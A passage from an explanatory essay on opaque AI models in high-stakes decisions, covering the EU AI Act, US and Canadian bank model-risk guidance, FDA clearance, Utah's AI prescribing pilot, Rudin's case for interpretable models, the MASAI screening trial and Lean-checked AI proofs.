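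In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case that Górski mentions, the court accepted a justification in place of an explanation. The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the chance of rearrest. The court allowed the formula to stay secret because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. That protects a defendant if those reasons would have led to the same sentence without the score, but it is hard to tell whether the score influenced the judge.

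Language models make this problem more urgent. Górski suggests that they could draft justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to reduce errors. He acknowledges that the models can present false information as fact. A fluent letter could also make a wrong refusal more persuasive, as the experiments on human oversight suggest. An authority that receives such a letter could test it by changing the fact the lender cites and running the model again. For example, if the lender cites debt but the model still refuses the applicant when the debt is set to zero, debt was not the deciding reason.

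## What must regulators be shown before a model is used?

An authority can test a lender's letter only after the lender has refused someone, but regulators can also set conditions before a model makes any decisions. The main rules for high-risk AI in the European Union, for bank models in the United States and Canada, and for medical devices in the United States do not ban models whose outputs nobody can explain, even though Samek and colleagues argued in 2017 that opacity is a serious problem. Opacity can still affect how much a company has to document, test and restrict a model, and the effect differs between fields.

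### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Opacity was one of the EU's reasons for passing the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official introduction to the law, says it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or a public benefit. Yet the Act's nine outright bans, on practices such as social scoring, depend on what a system does or what someone uses it for. The Act classes credit scoring, sorting CVs and marking exams as high-risk uses, which are legal if the system meets certain requirements.

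Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. They must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. This last requirement applies only "where applicable", which allows for systems that cannot do this.

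Suppose a network estimates an applicant's risk of not repaying a loan at 18%. The developer could tell the lender that about 18 in every 100 applicants with this score failed to repay, that the score is less reliable for people under 21, and that it does not work for business loans. A loan officer could then interpret the score without knowing why this applicant received it. These disclosures would probably satisfy a narrow reading of Article 13. A court might expect more, but the article does not apply yet, so no court has had to decide.

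Article 14 is about human oversight. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
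- stop the system safely.

Overseers can do much of this without seeing a model's reasons. A doctor who knows that a network performs badly on blurred scans can reject its reading of a blurred scan, whatever the network relied on. Deciding when to override the network on an ordinary scan is harder. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert warns that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached its result.

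Article 14 does not require the developer to use an interpretable model or to give the reasons for each output. It also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. The reviewer in the earlier example, who corrected 20 errors and introduced 19 new ones, could still have all the knowledge and powers on the list. The article is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by facial recognition. At least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

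The Act requires more than human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the oversight article's aim of reducing risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements". Those requirements cover matters such as data quality, record keeping, accuracy and robustness, and a developer can meet many of them by testing a model without examining its internal workings.

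Systems for credit scoring, hiring and most other uses on the Act's list can go on sale without a regulator's approval. The developer checks its own compliance and keeps technical documentation, including a description of the system's general logic and main design choices, in case an authority asks for it. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's approval process, which often involves an outside assessor.

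### Later deadlines and missing standards

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses on the Act's list, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested these standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a new one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others are still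 in development.

That first standard covers quality management, or how a company organises and checks its work. Developers therefore still have no agreed technical test for whether a system is transparent enough under Article 13 or allows adequate oversight under Article 14.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment did little except give the EU more time. The extra time is useful if the standards are published, since developers would otherwise have to guess what "sufficiently transparent" means. The delay also leaves people without these protections for at least another year.

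The EU does not bar a high-risk system just because it is opaque. Opacity will probably make compliance more expensive, though, because a developer that cannot explain individual outputs has to find other ways to help people interpret them. The added cost depends largely on the missing standards.

### How American banks validated a model

American bank regulators had a detailed approach to risky models before deep learning became successful. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known as SR 11-7. It covered models for lending, pricing investments and many other purposes. Regulators expected banks to validate each model and keep evidence of the validation, but did not approve each model themselves.

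The guidance was built around "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough authority to get it changed. To validate a model, reviewers assessed whether its design was sound, compared its predictions with what later happened, and kept monitoring it once it was in use.

Comparing predictions with outcomes does not require anyone to understand a model's reasons. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank expects 400 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is

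√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 19.6,

and the number of defaults should fall between about 362 and 438 in 95% of years. If 480 borrowers default, the bank should investigate. (In a recession many people get into difficulty together, so a real test would have to allow a wider range.) The calculation is the same for a three-line rule and a deep network.

Reviewers could also make small changes to a model's inputs to see whether the output changes by a reasonable amount. If one more percentage point of debt raised an applicant's estimated risk from 4% to 15%, the model might be unstable. This test also works on a black box, although reviewers can try only a small share of the possible changes.

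During monitoring, banks were supposed to track how often staff overrode a model and whether the overrides led to better results. If they consistently did, the model probably needed revision. Few rules on human oversight require this evidence, which would show whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

The soundness of a deep network's design was harder to assess. Under the guidance, banks were expected to document the theory and logic behind a model and to support them with published research where possible. A bank can document a network's layers, training data and error rate, but cannot explain why the resulting weights make debt matter more for one applicant than for another. Banks were advised to restrict or suspend the use of a model with significant deficiencies, and to reject it if they could not fix them. The guidance did not specify whether being unable to explain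 a model was a significant deficiency, so each bank had to decide for itself whether it could accept an opaque one.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, the old guidance had led banks to spend heavily on compliance, and the industry thought examiners were applying it too rigidly, especially to small banks.

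The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability once, in its discussion of sound design. It suggests that examining the underlying theory matters for some models, but that for others a bank may find it easier to use checks "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore compare a network's predictions with those of a simpler model and investigate where they differ, instead of using interpretability measures.

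Benchmarking can reveal errors, but two models trained on the same records may share a shortcut, as the discussion of disagreeing networks showed. The 2011 guidance warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

The new guidance also carries much less force. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous review of models that matter more to a bank's business.

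The guidance leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, including a network that turns an application form into a risk score. It doesn't cover a language model that reads the applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal, although such a model may be even harder to validate. Regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems themselves. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers must therefore work out many of the problems, especially with AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, said that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

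### Canada's approach from 2027

Canada's rules are broader. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to banks, insurers and trust companies. It covers all kinds of AI. How explainable a model is expected to be depends on its purpose, its autonomy, its possible effects on customers and other regulations. A model that refuses mortgages would presumably need to be more explainable than one that forecasts how much cash an ATM needs.

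An independent reviewer must assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. If the model is a black box, the institution should consider whether it needs other controls, such as narrower use or closer monitoring. The institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if it compensates for them, or if the people responsible justify using the model anyway. The second option could make the requirement quite weak, depending on which justifications supervisors accept.

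OSFI's *Backgrounder* states that the guideline does not prohibit any type of model. During the consultation, institutions asked what to do about vendors' black-box models and vendors unwilling to share documentation. OSFI replied that it had made no exception for either, and that each institution was responsible for obtaining adequate documentation. So although a model's complexity would not rule it out, a vendor's refusal to share documentation could prevent a sale.

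| | US guidance of 2011 | US guidance of 2026 | Canada from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Theory and logic to be documented | One of several ways to check soundness | Level depends on the model's use and effects |
| Generative AI | Not addressed | Excluded | Included |
| Main scope | Banks, according to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, insurers and trust companies |
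| Model with serious weaknesses | Restrict its use, or reject it if they cannot be fixed | Adjust or redevelop it where warranted | Approval possible with compensating controls or a justification |

In Canadian finance, an opaque model will need additional review, and perhaps additional controls, before approval. In the United States, the 2026 guidance makes opacity less of an obstacle than it was. Credit law may give American lenders a stronger reason to care about explanations, because it still requires them to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

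### How the FDA clears medical AI

In the United States, software that diagnoses a disease or recommends treatment can be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review most such devices before they go on sale. The evidence it requires depends on the risk and on whether a similar product already exists:

- Most AI devices receive clearance because the manufacturer shows that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market.
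- A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through a process called De Novo, in which the FDA also sets requirements for later devices of the same type.
- The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

IDx-DR, the program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, went through the De Novo process in 2018. The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care clinics. The program detected 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. It recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being screened again in 12 months.

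A regulator can use these figures to estimate the consequences of using the program. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the program will refer about 87 of them and miss 13, and it will send about 95 healthy patients to a specialist. The FDA could compare this with what happens to patients who never get an eye examination. These calculations don't require knowing why the program referred a particular patient. The FDA does require a full technical description of the algorithm for devices of this type, but that description does not explain individual results.

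In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles on the transparency of medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to tell users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations, and to explain its logic when that information is available. They do not rule out devices whose logic nobody can explain.

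Opacity has a clearer legal effect on software that helps doctors make decisions. A 2016 law excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on the software. A program that cites a guideline and the patient's test results may qualify, but one that gives only an unexplained risk score probably will not and may need FDA review. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, even if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

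How safe it is to rely on measured performance depends on how good the tests are. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 126 of them, the evaluation used only existing patient data. For 93, the summary did not report testing at more than one site. The manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries show, but a doctor reading those summaries could not rule out that a device relied on a shortcut specific to one hospital. Even testing at several hospitals might miss a network that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.

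Opacity makes little difference to whether the FDA will authorise a diagnostic program with good test results. But it can subject software for doctors to a review the software would otherwise avoid, and so raise its cost.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators can also let a model start work under close supervision and relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Patients fill in a health questionnaire and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Physicians review the system's work in three stages, Bruce (2026) reported for Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

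The system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Fixed rules, or "hard stops", block it from treating certain people or pass them to a clinician. These people include anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that future proposals for new prescriptions must have similar rules. The rules limit the harm a bad analysis can do, and a regulator can read and test them even if it cannot follow how the system analyses a photograph.

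Accounts of the three stages differ. The table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the state's general description of how such pilots work.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
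| 2 | The system prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions monthly |

According to the state, a pilot can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot. These are all measures of performance, and the state's description does not require the system to explain its choices.

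Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure of performance, because automation bias could raise the agreement rate if physicians see the system's recommendation before forming their own view. A record of no missed hard stops also leaves some doubt. A system that missed one in every 100 patients it should have stopped would still have about a 5% chance of missing none in 300 such cases. And if only a few patients in the first stage are pregnant, for example, the record is weak evidence of how reliably the system identifies pregnancy.

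The final stage catches much less. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 59% chance of missing all five. Patient reports may reveal some of the errors the sample misses, and a critical failure or severe reaction must bring back full review by physicians. This risk may be reasonable for mild acne, but the same sampling rate would be hard to defend for a drug that can kill.

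In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the state's supervision of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since removed two drugs from the pilot's list and changed the requirement for advancing to the next stage. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, so it might have advanced with hardly any experience of some drugs. It now needs 250 for each group of medications, which guards against the problem that misled researchers with pooled X-rays, where a good overall figure hid poor performance within each hospital.

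Utah can relax its own rules about who may practise medicine, but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact, so the state's approval does not settle either question.

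## Should high-stakes decisions be limited to models people can understand?

Utah's pilot, like most of the rules for banks and medical devices, lets a company use an opaque model if the model performs well enough under supervision. Rudin would set a stricter condition. Her case for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions has three premises:

1. The people who use such a model, or whose lives it affects, need to know how it works.
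2. Post-hoc explanations cannot reliably tell them, because an explanation may not match what the model computed.
3. An interpretable model can usually be just as accurate.

If all three claims are true, a black box has drawbacks and no benefits. The tests of explanation methods largely support her distrust of them, at least for someone challenging a single decision. The claim about accuracy matters most, because if it is false, someone has to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a readable model.

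Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from understanding the results, correcting the data and training again. After many projects in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

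### Three rules against COMPAS

Her best-known example is COMPAS, the commercial risk score that American courts consult on bail and parole. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced short lists such as this one:

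- Predict a new charge for a man aged 18 to 20.
- Predict one for anybody aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences.
- Predict one for anybody with more than three earlier offences.
- Otherwise predict none.

On people left out of the training data, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. That gap is much smaller than the variation of about two percentage points between test groups. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, did no better. None of these methods is very accurate, given that predicting no new charge for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time.

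CORELS can also prove that nobody will find a better list of the same kind for the same data. It gives each list a score, where lower is better:

score = share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of rules.

An extra rule is therefore worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of predictions. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and is wrong 34% of the time, for a score of 0.355. If the first two rules of another list misclassify 35% of the people, its score cannot fall below 0.36, whatever rules follow. CORELS discards that list and every other list that begins with the same two rules, and continues until no alternatives remain. The resulting certificate of optimality applies only to the training data and to lists built from the conditions the algorithm was given.

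COMPAS is not a deep network, though people often cite this comparison against deep networks. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, people could interpret it if it were published. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret questionnaire with more than 130 factors. The result for random forests is better evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy.

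A long questionnaire also creates more chances for error. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 factors is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For the three facts in the rule list, it is about 3%. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. The COMPAS score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider separately. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score includes it, but anyone reading the three rules can see what they omit.

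A readable list can still be unfair. Like COMPAS, this one wrongly predicted new charges much more often for black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the black people in the data were younger on average and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white people. None of the best lists used race, even when the team let CORELS consider it. Because the list is readable, it is easier to argue about whether a court should rely on age and past offences, given that a criminal record partly reflects whom the police choose to stop.

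### Accuracy on tables, images and text

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, or tables whose entries already mean something to a person, such as age or debt. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables, shows how much results depend on the choice of method. For predicting quantities, the best methods were usually Explainable Boosting Machines, which add up learned curves as the readable pneumonia model did, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For sorting cases into categories, such as borrowers who will and won't repay, no method was consistently best. So if a bank tries one interpretable method and finds it inaccurate, that is little evidence that the bank needs a black box.

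*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares logistic regression, which a statistician can interpret, with several black boxes, including XGBoost and TabPFN. XGBoost combines many decision trees. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained on many other tables before it is given a new one. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Ordinary neural network | TabPFN variant |
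|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.852 | 0.773 | 0.816 | 0.886 |
| Masses on mammograms | 0.916 | 0.857 | 0.892 | 0.938 |

Logistic regression beat XGBoost and the ordinary neural network on both datasets, as Rudin would expect, but lost to the TabPFN variant. A random forest also beat logistic regression very narrowly on the mammogram data, with 0.919. On the breast cancer data, the TabPFN variant's lead of 0.034 over logistic regression means it would correctly rank about three more of every 100 pairs of patients with different outcomes. These are only two of the 74 datasets in that part of the test, all fairly small.

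The newest black boxes also lead a larger comparison called TabArena. Its 51 datasets, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), were selected from 1,053 to represent real-world tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in the top ten is now either a tabular foundation model or a program that automatically tunes and combines other models. The ranking uses Elo points, a system from chess that reflects how often one method beats another. TabPFN-3.5 leads a rival called TabFM by 84 points, which corresponds to winning

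1 / (1 + 10^(−84/400)) ≈ 62%

of comparisons. But Elo does not measure the size of a win. A method that was better by a tenth of a percentage point on every table would win every time, so a lender cannot tell from the ranking how many bad loans a black box would prevent.

Interpretable models lose the most accuracy when the outcome depends on a combination of several facts. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that models that add up separate contributions remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but not where complex interactions dominate. As an extreme case, suppose three genes are each active in half of all patients, and a patient reacts badly to a drug when exactly one or all three are active. Knowing the state of one or two of the genes leaves the risk at 50%, so a model limited to single facts and pairs would give every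 patient that same risk. Adding a term for all three genes would solve the problem, but the 46 facts in the pneumonia model form 15,180 groups of three, far too many for a doctor to inspect.

*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal activations into interpretable features. The network matched black-box models on several tabular datasets and was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on one. People interpreting it still have to trust the description of each feature, which is harder to verify than a condition such as "debt above 60%".

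Photographs lack the ready-made entries of a table, but Rudin argues that engineers can still build some interpretability into an image network without losing accuracy, for example by making it compare parts of a new image with parts of known cases. A radiologist could then see which earlier case the network matched to the new image, though not how it measured the similarity. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that inherently interpretable designs "remain largely unexplored" and that only 18.8% of studies used any explanation method, usually a heatmap added afterwards. The studies with explanations had slightly more accurate models, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Such heatmaps don't change the model's calculations, so they don't show whether an interpretable design would be less accurate.

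For text, present methods involve a trade-off between performance and traceability. Google's neural translations scored higher than those of the more traceable phrase-based system, and OpenAI's sparse language models were easier to trace but less capable.

Rudin has proposed two laws. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. It would probably rule out COMPAS, but closer cases would be disputed, such as whether an AUC of 0.852 is equal to one of 0.886. The weaker law would require a company selling a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. That would give hospitals and courts the figures they need to judge the trade-off, provided someone independent does the comparison. Otherwise the seller would have little reason to look hard for a good interpretable model, because, as Rudin points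 out, a company can charge for each prediction of a secret formula but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

### Is tested performance enough?

Some medical ethicists and scientists reject the premise that people need to know how a model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. The argument runs as follows:

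1. Medicine rightly uses treatments that nobody can fully explain, if careful tests show that they work.
2. A plausible explanation is a poor substitute for such tests.
3. Choosing a less accurate model because it is readable means more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary treatment.

A hospital may therefore use an opaque model for a particular task once tests have shown that it does that task reliably.

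Medical history gives good reason to distrust explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more than the tumour, because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of those people developed lung cancer and more died.

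Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* reports similar views from people who build or study medical AI. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that doctors use MRI scanners without understanding how they work. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School is more worried that nobody knows how often the new programs raise false alarms or miss disease over time.

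Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients transparent or free of bias, and recommend thorough validation instead. But Ghassemi considers explanations useful for auditing and monitoring whole systems, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. This distinction fits the evidence well, since explanations have helped engineers find faults such as a model's reliance on the source tag on horse pictures, but have seldom helped reviewers catch a particular mistake. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of the criticisms but still defend explanations as useful in clinical work.

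Defenders of tested performance also argue that the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study was accurate for patients who received the usual care. The mistake, they say, would have been to use it to decide who could safely go without that care, which nobody had tested. This is a fair point, but a hospital has to notice that it is asking a different question, and the team in the study noticed because a readable model showed the odd pattern.

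The comparison with drugs has limits. A pill has the same ingredients in every hospital, while a network's input changes with the scanner, the staff and the patients. Regulators usually approve a drug after trials that follow patients, but nearly all the AI devices in Eric Wu's survey of FDA summaries had been evaluated only on existing data. Zachary Lipton, who proposed the strict test of transparency, told Undark that such data often come from a jumble of sources that doesn't represent any real process. Most medical AI has not yet met the standard of evidence that justifies trusting drugs.

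### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides the strongest evidence of this kind for an opaque system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, a deep-learning program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists but did not explain its score.

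*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

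| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group narrowly met the target, because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.20. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI also detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

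The increase in sensitivity may overstate the benefit. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Since the researchers assigned the women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years. Doctors might have found some of them later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

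Even so, MASAI provides much better evidence than a test on stored images. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, warns that accuracy, faithful explanations, users' understanding and benefit to patients are separate properties, and that evidence of one does not replace testing the others. MASAI measured the results of the whole arrangement, including the radiologists, so its figures already include any effect of the program's marks making some of them less careful.

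At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting a program work alone. It also did not compare the program with an interpretable one. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds the arguments against black boxes that work alone compelling, but does not extend them to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

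### What a good test record leaves out

A trial shows how a model performs under the trial's conditions. Hospitals later buy new scanners and install new versions of the software, and a decline in performance can take a long time to detect. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year at MASAI's rate would expect about 16 interval cancers. If the program became worse and the rate rose to 2 per 1,000, the clinic would expect 20. The count varies by about 4 from year to year by chance, so the clinic could not distinguish the decline from bad luck, and it would have to wait two years for each count. Pooling figures from many clinics would help, as would watching for earlier signs, such as a sudden change in the share of mammograms with high scores.

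Outside medicine, reliability can be impossible to measure properly. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of those approved fail to repay. The lender knows that 5% of its approved applicants defaulted, but not how many of the 300 it refused would have repaid. Likewise, a court that detains a defendant will never learn whether the person would have committed a crime if released. A lender could find out by approving a few doubtful applicants at random, but few people would accept a court that released defendants that way.

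A record of accuracy also does little to help a person who disputes a decision. A patient and a doctor both want the correct diagnosis, so a good record is useful to both of them. But telling a borrower who was refused a loan that the lender's model is right 92% of the time gives the borrower no specific reason to contest. European and American law both recognise a claim to reasons in such cases. A lender does not always need an interpretable model to meet that claim, since it can also give counterfactuals for a black box, which describe changes to the application that would have led to approval.

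Some critics of black boxes argue that people can take responsibility for a decision only if they can give reasons for it. A doctor might reply that nobody expects doctors to know the chemistry of a blood test, only to order the right test and allow for its known errors. That reply seems good when a model's output is one piece of evidence among several. It is less convincing for a judge, who must justify a sentence with reasons the law accepts.

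An interpretable model can fail this standard too. The Broward County rules rate a 19-year-old man as high risk because of his age and sex. That reason is clear and accurate, and he can check it, but he cannot change it and may reasonably object that it has nothing to do with his conduct.

### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

Doctors, judges and loan officers are also hard to understand, and critics of transparency rules see a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues suggest that people expect too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, who rejects their argument, sets it out in two premises:

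1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The claim about human transparency is partly true. An investigator can rerun a network with only a defendant's race changed, but a judge cannot forget a case and hear it again with a different defendant. But people's mistakes are usually easier to anticipate. No driver would mistake a school bus for an ostrich because of a faint change in its colours, as AlexNet did.

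Different standards for machines and people could be justified even if both were equally opaque. A doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, and a colleague may notice it, but if 100 hospitals install the same program, they all get the same blind spot, and a second opinion from the program repeats it. Hospitals also cannot hire a doctor with a readable brain, but they may be able to buy a readable model. If that model is as accurate as the opaque one, the opacity of doctors is no reason to reject it.

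Some fields already hold people and models to the same standard. American lenders, for example, must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model made the decision. The objection that models face a double standard is strongest where requiring transparency would reduce accuracy. Radiologists cannot fully explain how they recognise a tumour, and if a network reliably found more of the dangerous cancers than they did, rejecting it because its decisions could not be explained would harm patients.

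### Answers that people can check directly

People can trust some answers without knowing how a model found them or how often it has been right before, because they can check the answers themselves. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm the answer 83 and 97 with one multiplication.

Mathematicians can now check much harder answers in this way. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, found with an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture, from 2009, implies that to answer yes-or-no questions about most random data, ordinary computers don't need to look up enormously more pieces of the data than quantum computers do. Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed it, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026)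 that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because other experts had gone through it and Lean had certified it. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. People still need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, but they don't need to trust the model that wrote the steps.

Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 200 days. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, some with Lean certificates, hardly anyone had yet understood any of the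 proofs, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Understanding can come later, as it did when Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) worked through the AI's proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* and rewrote it for other researchers around four main steps.

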